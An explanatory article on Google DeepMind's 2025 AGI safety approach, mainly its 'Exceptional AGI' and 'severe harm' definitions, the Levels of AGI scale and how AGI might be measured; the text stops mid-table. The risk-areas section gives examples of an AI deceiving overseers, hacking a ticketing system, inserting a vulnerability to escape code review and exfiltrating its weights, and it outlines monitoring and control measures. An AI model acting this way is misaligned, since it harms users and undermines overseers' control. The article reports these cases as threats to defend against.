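# "Exceptional AGI" and "severe harm": how Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach defines its scope

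## What is Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is a paper about how to keep very capable AI systems from doing catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published it on 2 April 2025. The 145-page paper has thirty authors. Rohin Shah is the first author, and the others include Alex Irpan; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist; the governance researcher Allan Dafoe; and Anca Dragan, who was also first author of the company's announcement of the paper.

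In that announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Dragan, Shah and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and write that it could be here within the coming years. Other definitions are in use, including among the same people. Legg is one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that the laboratory launched in September 2026. Its launch essay, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, uses the term only for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a stricter test than "most cognitive tasks". Legg told the Financial Times that month that it was too early to declare AGI achieved.

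The 2025 paper deals with foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data that can then serve many purposes, as Google's Gemini models do. Gradient descent trains a model by measuring how far its output is from the desired one, slightly adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error, and repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

The paper calls itself "a roadmap rather than a solution", describes its approach as exploratory, and stresses in its discussion of limitations that it is a research agenda with many problems still open. In episode 45 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) suggested to Samuel Albanie, a co-author, that most of the content would be familiar to anyone who already followed the field. Albanie did not dispute this. Albanie said the paper was meant to set out the approach and its justifications so that people inside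 and outside the company could criticise it, and to check the evidence for assumptions that had been implicit in the research.

Google DeepMind keeps its rules for testing models and adding safeguards in a document separate from this paper, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it first issued in May 2024. Shah and colleagues say the company uses the framework to put the misuse part of their strategy into practice.

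### The four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort AI dangers into four areas according to what a developer would have to do about them, which depends mainly on who, if anyone, intends harm. Most other lists sort dangers by subject, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, and loss of human control.

In misuse, the user is the adversary and intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent. The paper's example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "Using" a system here includes modifying or deploying it, so misuse also covers someone who modifies a model to remove its safeguards and then does damage with it.

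In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, a system might confidently give answers that pass human overseers' checks even though it knows they are wrong. In a more everyday example from the announcement, someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken.

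The paper interprets "knowingly" very broadly in this definition. A system causes harm knowingly if the harm came about for an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the reason into words. It is enough that researchers could detect the factor by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. On this reading, a loan-assessment system that marks applicants down for belonging to a minority group is misaligned, even if it is not plotting anything. So is an assistant that praises an argument because the user has said they like it.

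Google DeepMind is nevertheless most worried about plotting. It uses the term deceptive alignment for a system that pursues a long-term goal its developers do not share, knows that they do not share it, and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. In its example, developers train a coding system by rewarding it each time one of its proposed changes goes into use. The system learns to pursue getting its changes into use, but the developers wanted good code. At first the difference hardly shows. Then the developers, pleased with the results, give the system more permissions and watch it less closely, and it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

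A mistake involves no adversary. The AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it, and black out the area. What separates this from misalignment is where the cause lies. The authors give the example of a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who happens to be at a funeral: nothing in the model or its training contained the fact that made the joke hurtful. (The announcement speaks of "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes". The area is the same.)

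Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour or to one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented. One of the paper's examples is humans gradually losing control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities. The definition also includes timescale, because structural risks build up slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them, whereas a mistake happens over a few outputs.

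These areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues say they are not exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the laboratory, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The areas also differ from the topics other writers use. The first International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a single topic. Shah and colleagues' scheme classifies it as misuse if a person deliberately tries to cause it, misalignment if an AI system takes control without anyone intending it to, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over control.

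The paper addresses only misuse and misalignment. The authors expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and think structural risks require norms and institutions that no single developer can provide.

### The plan

The plan for preventing misuse is to keep people who want to do great damage away from the capabilities that would help them. The developer works out which capabilities those are and tests each model for them. If a model lacks them, the developer can argue on that basis that it needs no special safeguards. If it has them, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, restricts the dangerous functions to vetted users, and protects the weights from theft, because a thief could undo the refusals with a little further training. A red team then plays the attacker and tries to get past these safeguards. The plan has two defences against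 misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intended. To do this, they must be able to tell good outputs from bad ones even when the model is more capable than they are. The plan proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge AI systems. For example, two copies of a model might point out the flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The second defence limits the damage if the training has failed. The developer treats the model like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can reach, logging what it does, and using an automatic monitor that takes little compute to pass suspicious cases to a more capable one. For both misuse and misalignment, the developer would gather the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

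Much of this approach depends on research that had not succeeded when the paper came out, as the paper acknowledges. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that training alone can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around its refusals. They consider interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, too young to provide the checks they want from it. They also think the difficulty of preventing misalignment could fall anywhere between a case where existing training methods are largely enough and one where nobody can effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities. They call technical work "only half of the picture", with governance as the other half, because an attacker shut out by one company can turn to a less careful company's model.

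The authors are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that developers will have built it by 2030. Partly for this reason, they favour measures that a company could quickly add to the way it already trains models. This is also the main reason they give little space to slower, more theoretical work, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, though they think it is worth funding.

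Shah and colleagues consider their plan closest to one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out in 2023, but with much more weight on robust training, monitoring and security. OpenAI had made automating alignment research its main aim, while Shah and colleagues would use automation to speed up the work without making it their goal. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, called these remarks "subtle jabs" at the two rivals. They take up one short paragraph in the paper and read more like a statement of differences.

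### The two limits

A plan for every AI system and every kind of harm would be unmanageable, and Shah and colleagues narrow theirs with two definitions.

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety defines its scope by the type of AI system and the type of outcome. The system is "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)", whose performance equals or surpasses "the 99th percentile of skilled adults" on "a wide range of non-physical tasks". The level comes from Levels of AGI, a grading scheme that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. The outcome is severe harm, which means "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This definition deliberately includes no number.

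Exceptional AGI describes how capable a system the safety methods have to handle. A check that relies on a human expert to spot errors may work for a system that performs like an average professional but fail for one that outperforms nearly all professionals. Severe harm describes how bad an outcome has to be before the plan is meant to prevent it. The grid agent that burns out a transmission line has caused harm, but a local power cut is too small to count as severe harm to humanity.

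Neither definition implies the other. An Exceptional AGI could cause a lot of minor damage that the paper does not address. A much less capable system might still contribute to a severe harm if it were unusually good at one dangerous thing, such as finding ways to make a pathogen more potent. The authors acknowledge that they cannot name a single level at which the risks will appear, because different severe harms depend on different capabilities. They offer Exceptional AGI "for illustrative purposes".

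The summary at the front of the paper gives Exceptional AGI a firmer role than an illustration would normally have. It derives what the approach covers and what it leaves for later from that level, together with a focus on what foundation models learn through gradient descent. The reference to gradient descent may be looser than it looks. When Filan asked how much change in technology the plan could absorb, Albanie answered that abandoning the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would not upset it. Even evolutionary search, which improves a system by variation and selection without gradients, might fit the paper's idea of the current paradigm, but AI made by copying a human brain into a computer would not.

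People disagreed from the week the plan appeared about how precise it needed to be. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, said that AGI was too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the approach could apply to more than one definition of AGI and that a strict one was "not central to our argument". If the spokesperson is right, a vague definition does the plan little harm, but then the purpose of the 99th-percentile threshold is unclear. It is also unclear which adults count as skilled, and whether anyone could establish that a system had overtaken 99 per cent of them on a wide range of tasks. The phrase "significantly harm humanity" leaves open how many deaths or how much destruction would qualify, who decides, and what happens with serious harms that fall below the threshold. It is also an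 open question whether either definition changes what the company does as it builds and releases these systems.

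## What does "Exceptional AGI" mean?

Exceptional AGI is the second-highest of six levels in Levels of AGI, the grading scheme from which Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach takes its threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) set out the scheme in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which they first released in November 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, later co-wrote the 2025 approach.

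Morris and colleagues wrote the paper because people were using "AGI" to mean very different things. In 2023, some researchers already applied the word to ChatGPT and similar chatbots. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reserved it for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues hoped that a common scale would help researchers compare models and regulators set clear criteria, without everyone first having to agree on where AGI begins.

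### The six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, beginning with the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. They used these to develop six principles they think any definition of AGI should meet.

1. Capabilities, not processes. What matters is what a system can do, however it does it. Consciousness is therefore no requirement, and neither is likeness to the human brain, which Mark Gubrud had included when he introduced the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology.
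2. Generality and performance. A system needs both breadth and skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough at either.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, for example by learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help.
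4. Potential, not deployment. A demonstration that the system can do the tasks is enough. Laws or social objections might keep it out of use, but they have no bearing on how capable it is.
5. Ecological validity. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, including artistic and social ones, even where other tasks would be easier to score automatically.
6. A path, not a single endpoint. The model here is the scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, which made it easier to discuss self-driving cars by degrees.

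Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs a body. Gary Marcus proposed that an AGI should be able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which would require a robot. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition. Most earlier definitions had done the same, and robotics was lagging behind the rest of AI. They accept that a system may need experience of the physical world to acquire some kinds of knowledge, but even then they would treat a body as a means of reaching AGI and not as part of the test. They think physical skills make a system more general, but a system could reach Level 4 without them.

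The definition includes learning new skills because developers cannot foresee every task people will give a general system, so it has to be able to learn the ones they did not prepare it for. Morris and colleagues also think this ability could speed up progress from one level to the next. Shah and colleagues mention it when they define Exceptional AGI for their discussion of forecasts, but omit it from the shorter definition in their summary. In their plan, they defer the risks of the most powerful kinds of learning that happen after training.

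### The two axes and the six levels

The scheme grades systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. In their table, Morris and colleagues divide generality into only two columns. "Narrow" covers a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

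| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
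| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (such a system would be artificial superintelligence) |

The examples come from the 2024 version of the paper, so the chatbots are those of 2023, and "none" means none at that time. Morris and colleagues judged those chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall.

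The boundary between the top two levels is hard to draw even in chess, where players have numerical ratings. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at Level 4. Shah and colleagues cite it, along with the Go program AlphaGo, as an early example of superhuman performance, which would put it at Level 5. Later chess programs clearly belong at Level 5. By 2024 the best had an Elo rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives it an expected win rate of 98.8 per cent.

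Generality has drawn more criticism than performance. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) say that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody can reasonably forecast an AI agent's effects without knowing how general it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure such systems, reproduces their alternative scale. Its five levels are a single task, a family of related tasks such as board games, several different domains, the majority of human cognitive domains, and all human cognitive domains. A "wide range of non-physical tasks" could describe any of the last three. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range, which allows for degrees, but they mark none between narrow and general.

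### Which adults count as skilled

Morris and colleagues' percentile levels compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. In their example of writing in English, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English.

This rule makes the thresholds far more demanding than a comparison with all adults would. For example, if 10,000 out of 1,000,000 adults can read X-rays, and all of them do it better than anyone without the training, then 100 people are above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The 99th percentile of all adults has 10,000 people above it, which is everyone who can read X-rays, so a system could reach that threshold by outperforming only people who have never learned to read them.

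In the same population, 5,000 people would outperform a Level 2 system and 1,000 would outperform a Level 3 system. Even a Competent system would read X-rays better than 99.5 per cent of all adults, and an Exceptional one better than 99.99 per cent. In general, if a fraction *s* of adults has a skill, the *p*th percentile of skilled adults (with *p* written as a fraction) lies at 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) among all adults. For something nearly everyone can do, such as everyday conversation, *s* is close to 1 and the two percentiles are almost the same.

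What a level requires then depends heavily on who counts as having the skill, and Morris and colleagues give no rule beyond their English example. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 read X-rays for a living, and the comparison is with them, Level 4 leaves ten people above it instead of 100. For chess, the group might be everyone who knows the rules or everyone who plays in tournaments. Morris and colleagues do not always limit the comparison to skilled adults. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people are not skilled at drawing.

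They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest that a self-driving car might best be compared with a human driver using modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. The choice matters more as tools improve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, that better technology makes people more capable and so raises any threshold based on human performance. Their definition of superintelligence therefore allows the humans in the comparison only the technology of 2010.

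The comparison group depends on the task, so a system is compared with chemists on chemistry and with programmers on programming. Probably no one is in the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of fields, so an Exceptional AGI would be more like a team of leading specialists than one brilliant person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a more familiar standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, whom most specialists would beat in their own field.

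### How many tasks a system must pass

A system is rated at a given level if it reaches the required performance on "most" cognitive tasks, and its rating can shift by several levels depending on what "most" means. Suppose a system takes a test of ten tasks and scores at or above the 99th percentile on six, at the 92nd on three, and at the 40th on one.

If "most" means more than half, the six best results are enough to make the system Level 4. If it means nine in ten, the system is Level 3, because nine results are at or above the 90th percentile but only six are high enough for Level 4. If every result must meet the threshold, the system is only Level 1, because the 40th-percentile result is too low for Level 2.

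Morris and colleagues support more than one of these readings. They would accept, for practical purposes, that a system has reached a level once it passes the majority of a future benchmark at that level. But they also leave the exact proportion as an open research question, and expect it to be "a very high percentage" of the tasks. They think it will probably be below 100 per cent, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. On the stricter reading, the system in the example is not an Exceptional AGI.

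The rating also depends on how the testers divide up the tasks. If they split the one weak task into four narrower ones, and the system does equally badly on each, six of its thirteen results are now at the 99th percentile. That is less than half, so the same system drops from Level 4 to Level 3 under the majority rule.

Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks should be compulsory, but do not answer. If the weak task in the example were learning new skills, the system would still be Level 4 under the majority rule, despite being below the median at an ability named in the definition. Shah and colleagues do not specify whether any tasks are compulsory or what proportion of tasks is required.

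### Autonomy and the risks of the upper levels

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale from capability, because what a system can do does not determine how much people will let it do unsupervised. For each level of autonomy, they list the kinds of AI likely to make it practical and some of the risks it brings.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely to become practical with | Examples of risks |
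|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | No AI needed | Existing risks only |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI system work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
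| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

The level numbers on the capability and autonomy scales do not match. Exceptional AGI is Level 4 for capability but corresponds to Level 5 for autonomy, and "Expert" names both capability Level 3 and autonomy Level 4.

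Higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users can choose less autonomy than a system's capability allows. Morris and colleagues note that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will have reasons to use one that cannot, for example to teach a learner or because bad weather has made the sensors unreliable. Feng and colleagues, whose work *Defining AI Agents* summarises, separate capability and autonomy more sharply. They argue that developers can design a system's autonomy independently of its capability, and they measure autonomy by how much involvement the system requires from its user.

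Morris and colleagues list misalignment as the first risk of their highest autonomy level, even though they assume that a fully autonomous system can act as people intend without constant oversight and consult them when necessary. The danger is presumably that people will give full autonomy to a system that lacks these abilities.

Morris and colleagues also link risks to the capability levels. Below Expert AGI, they expect most of the danger to come from people misusing AI, whether by accident or out of malice. At Expert AGI, systems fail at fewer tasks but can replace workers in more industries. At Levels 4 and 5, they expect many of the concerns about extreme risks, including existential risks, to become real. Their example is a system that outperforms its human operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal.

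The passage that links the 99th percentile to severe risk is brief. Morris and colleagues rely on thought experiments from earlier writing about misalignment and offer no measurements showing that the danger rises at Level 4 rather than at Level 3. They say that a more complete analysis of the risks at each level still needs to be done.

### Where the level stands among other definitions

Morris and colleagues match several earlier definitions of AGI to their levels. They put the view that the chatbots of 2023 were AGI at Level 1. They think Level 2 best fits many of the others, including those of Legg and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Shanahan defined it as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human.

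Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Level 4, which they treat as the point where AI could replace human labour. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that employers would not hand a job over to a system until it outperformed people who do that job for a living. But outperforming the typical worker requires performing only slightly above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so OpenAI's wording would also fit Level 2. Morris and colleagues also have two reservations about the definition. Economic value may not capture every part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, and the definition seems to require that someone deploys the system.

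When Dragan and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's 2025 approach, they defined AGI at a level that corresponds roughly to Competent AGI, two levels below the Exceptional AGI that the safety plan considers. Under the DeepMind Institute's stricter definition, a system could be Exceptional on a wide range of tasks and still not count as AGI if it lacked even one cognitive capability of the human brain.

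Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, Dafoe and Samuel Albanie from the 2025 approach, also use "AGI" for the Competent level, but they describe it as median human performance, without the word "skilled". This makes little difference for common abilities, but it matters for rare ones. If only one adult in a hundred can read X-rays, the median adult cannot read them at all.

For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Morris and colleagues' Level 5 requires only that a system outperform every individual human. Exceptional AGI falls between Genewein and colleagues' two terms, and their report has no name for it. They note that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. The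 2025 approach covers Exceptional AGI but defers superintelligence, so anyone who adopted this looser usage would find the plan contradictory. Shah and colleagues use "superintelligence" for something far more extreme.

Genewein and colleagues see no need for finer distinctions because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They draw on a measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle represent and gives simpler tasks more weight. This score is an ideal that nobody can calculate in practice, and it has no natural break at the 99th percentile or anywhere else. Genewein and colleagues conclude that rough descriptions are enough as long as AGI and superintelligence are clearly far apart.

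### From "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional"

Morris and colleagues called this level "Virtuoso AGI" in 2023 and kept that name in the 2024 conference version of their paper. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional AGI". Their only explanation, in a footnote, is that the new term "better captures this capability level". Morris and colleagues adopted the new name when they revised their paper in September 2025. The threshold remained the 99th percentile throughout.

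The change can confuse readers who check the references. Shah and colleagues credit the definition of Exceptional AGI to the 2023 paper, and so does *Defining AI Agents*, which uses the new label in its table of levels. But copies of the cited paper from 2023 or 2024 use only the label "Virtuoso".

### An illustration, not a danger line

Shah and colleagues use the level both to help set the scope of the plan and to define "short timelines", by which they mean that Exceptional AGI arrives before the end of this decade. They note that the forecasts they collect often concern other thresholds. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder than Level 4. In October 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that an AI system would pass a demanding version of the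 Turing test by 2029 at 80 per cent. To pass, a system must convince at least two of three judges, in two-hour interviews, that it is human. Passing would be evidence that it can imitate a person in conversation, but not much evidence of how it compares with the best chemists or programmers. These forecasts support the general claim that very capable AI may come soon, but they do not estimate when AI will reach the 99th percentile.

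Shah and colleagues also call Exceptional AGI the threshold at which many concerns about the most severe risks are likely to emerge, citing Morris and colleagues. This is a stronger claim than the one in their introduction, where they use the level only as an illustration and say that no single level marks the point at which severe risks begin. The two statements can both be true if many dangers emerge around Level 4 and others emerge earlier or later. But a reader who saw only the statement about the threshold could easily conclude that AI below that level is safe.

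Morris and colleagues themselves give a reason to reject that reading. They warn that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter, and that strong knowledge of chemical engineering without equally strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Suppose a system scores at the 99th percentile in chemical engineering and at the 40th on nine other tasks. It is Level 1 overall, whichever meaning of "most" the testers choose, but someone could still use its chemical engineering skills. Morris and colleagues suggest connecting their levels to a policy that Anthropic released in 2023, which grades AI systems by the dangerous capabilities they may have and sets precautions for each grade.

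## Can anyone tell whether a system has reached that level?

Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI of any kind, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026), a report from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject. They therefore have none for Exceptional AGI. Such a test would need a list of tasks, scores from enough skilled people to show where their top 1 per cent begins, and a rule for combining a system's uneven results into one rating.

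### What a test would need

The tasks have to represent "a wide range of non-physical tasks", which nobody can list in full. They also have to be hard enough to separate very good people from the best. Suppose 5 per cent of radiologists get full marks on a test of reading X-rays. A system that also gets full marks is in the top 5 per cent, but the test cannot show whether it is in the top 1 per cent.

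The human scores are likely to be the most expensive part. Testers would give the same task to a sample of skilled adults and count how many the system beats. If they recruit 100 people at random, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that nobody is in the top 1 per cent. They would need about 300 people to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and far more to measure a percentile precisely. The table shows how precise the result would be if exactly 1 per cent of the sample beat the system.

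| Skilled people tested | Number who beat the system | Range for the system's true percentile (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 94.6 to 99.97 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 98.2 to 99.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 98.8 to 99.2 |

With 100 people, testers could not tell an Exceptional system from one in the middle of the Expert range. A test of fifty tasks, each in a different speciality, would need 50,000 specialists at 1,000 people per task. They would have to represent their fields fairly and include the very best people, whose time costs the most. Competitive chess already has ratings that would supply much of this data on human performance, but most occupations have nothing similar.

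The rule for combining the scores depends partly on what "most" tasks means, and the choice of meaning can move a system by several levels. Measurement error can also change the rating. Suppose a system is good enough to pass all ten tasks in a test, but each measurement has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent and the system must pass all ten tasks, it will get the correct rating only 35 per cent of the time. If it must pass at least nine, the figure is 74 per cent. A stricter rule guards against overrating a system with a serious weakness, but it also makes underrating more likely unless the testers measure every task very precisely.

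### What Morris and colleagues asked for

Morris and colleagues described a benchmark but left others to build it. They wanted it to cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the learning of new skills, and to include open-ended and interactive tasks, even though people might have to judge the results. They thought tests from psychology might be useful, but only once someone had checked that they suit machines. Since nobody can list every task a general system might do, they called for a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks.

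It is much easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it has reached it. Morris and colleagues say evaluators can rule a system out by finding a few tasks that people can typically do but it cannot. A finding that a system has reached the level is always provisional, because the system might fail the next task someone adds. They accept this because they think the remaining failures will eventually be so unusual that they hardly matter in practice.

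This asymmetry is awkward for a safety plan. A developer preparing for dangerous systems most needs to notice when one arrives, but a company that would rather not call its system Exceptional can usually point to some odd failure. Again, how odd a failure must be before testers may ignore it depends on what "most" means.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, proposes a percentage score for AI systems, with 100 per cent meaning AGI. The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. It covers ten domains, each worth 10 per cent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.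 Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, with example questions adapted from tests for people. Anyone can put these questions to a system and judge the answers by hand.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but GPT-5's results show how a single total can hide a missing ability. The model got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and none for storing long-term memories. Each domain counts for at most 10 per cent, so a system cannot make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at another, and it needs all ten for a full score. Below 100 per cent, the same total can describe very different systems. One that scored 90 might be slightly weak everywhere, or excellent in nine domains and unable to store long-term memories.

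Full marks on this test would not make a system Exceptional, because the test compares it with an educated adult and the Exceptional level requires it to match the top 1 per cent of specialists. A low mark in one domain, such as storing new information, could still count against that rating. Storing information is part of learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues include in their definition of a general system.

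The meaning of the jump from 27 to 57 also depends on whether the questions measure the same thing in people and machines. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, warns that a century of experience with human tests does not settle this. For instance, remembering a list of digits strains a person's working memory, but a language model may still have the whole list in its input. The same score could then reflect two different abilities, so testers could not assume that a model with a good score would cope with everyday tasks for which people rely on working memory.

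### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind researchers proposed their own method in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They present it as a follow-up to the Levels of AGI scheme. The paper's thirteen authors include Morris, Legg and Dafoe, and they thank Rohin Shah, the 2025 approach's first author, for his feedback.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. As in the Levels of AGI scheme, they consider only what a system can do, not how it does it.

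Testers would first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers aren't in any system's training data, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers would calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, which shows weaknesses that a single total would hide.

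Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

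The last profile sounds like Exceptional AGI, but meeting one would not guarantee meeting the other. The profile compares a system with a cross-section of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, whereas Exceptional AGI is defined against skilled adults. A system might therefore outperform 99 per cent of the sample at drafting contracts and still be worse than an ordinary lawyer. The profile is stricter about breadth, however, because it requires the 99th percentile on every faculty, while Morris and colleagues require it only on most tasks. A system that beat leading specialists at most kinds of work but was poor at ignoring distractions could be Exceptional without meeting the profile.

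Even within one faculty, the percentile depends on how testers combine the tasks. They could add up the results, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that it might be more informative to use a statistical model, such as item response theory, which accounts for some questions being harder than others. They also want testers to report how uncertain each result is. The questions may not isolate the ability they are meant to measure, and an AI system can give very different answers to the same question at different times.

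Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with invented systems and do not score any real ones. They think existing benchmarks are inadequate because there are large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and because many of the better tests are public, so models may have trained on them. Google DeepMind was working with academics on private replacements. The framework is closer to a usable procedure than the 2023 scheme, but it still lacks the necessary tests and human scores.

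### How broad is broad, and what counts as the system?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality comes in degrees would complicate any such test. They try out their own scale of generality on four systems in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They place the Go program AlphaGo at the first level above zero, because it does one thing, and a Waymo driverless car at the second. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at the third, for systems that work across several different domains. These placements are expert judgements, not test results. The scale separates AlphaGo from a chatbot, as the labels "narrow" and "general" already did, but gives two quite different chatbots the same grade. It also has no percentiles, so testers who used it with the levels of performance would have to decide how well a system must perform in a domain for that domain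 to count towards its breadth.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a system's profile can change without the underlying model changing, for example if a developer gives it tools or a memory. Burnell and colleagues conclude that tests should cover the whole system as people use it, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because a score for the bare model would not predict how the product behaves. But such a test may no longer measure what it was meant to. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result shows how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the same tools to the people it is compared with.

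It may become harder to decide what counts as one system. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect that AGI may come as societies of AI agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. If so, testers who examined each model separately could miss a group of models that together reached the level of Exceptional AGI.

### How the definitions compare as standards

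Aguilera Briones asks how well each definition would work as a public standard, one that independent judges could use to decide whether a system qualifies. Aguilera Briones rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria and deliberately gives no overall score.

| Criterion | Levels of AGI | *A Definition of AGI* | OpenAI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be turned into a test? | Partial | High | Partial |
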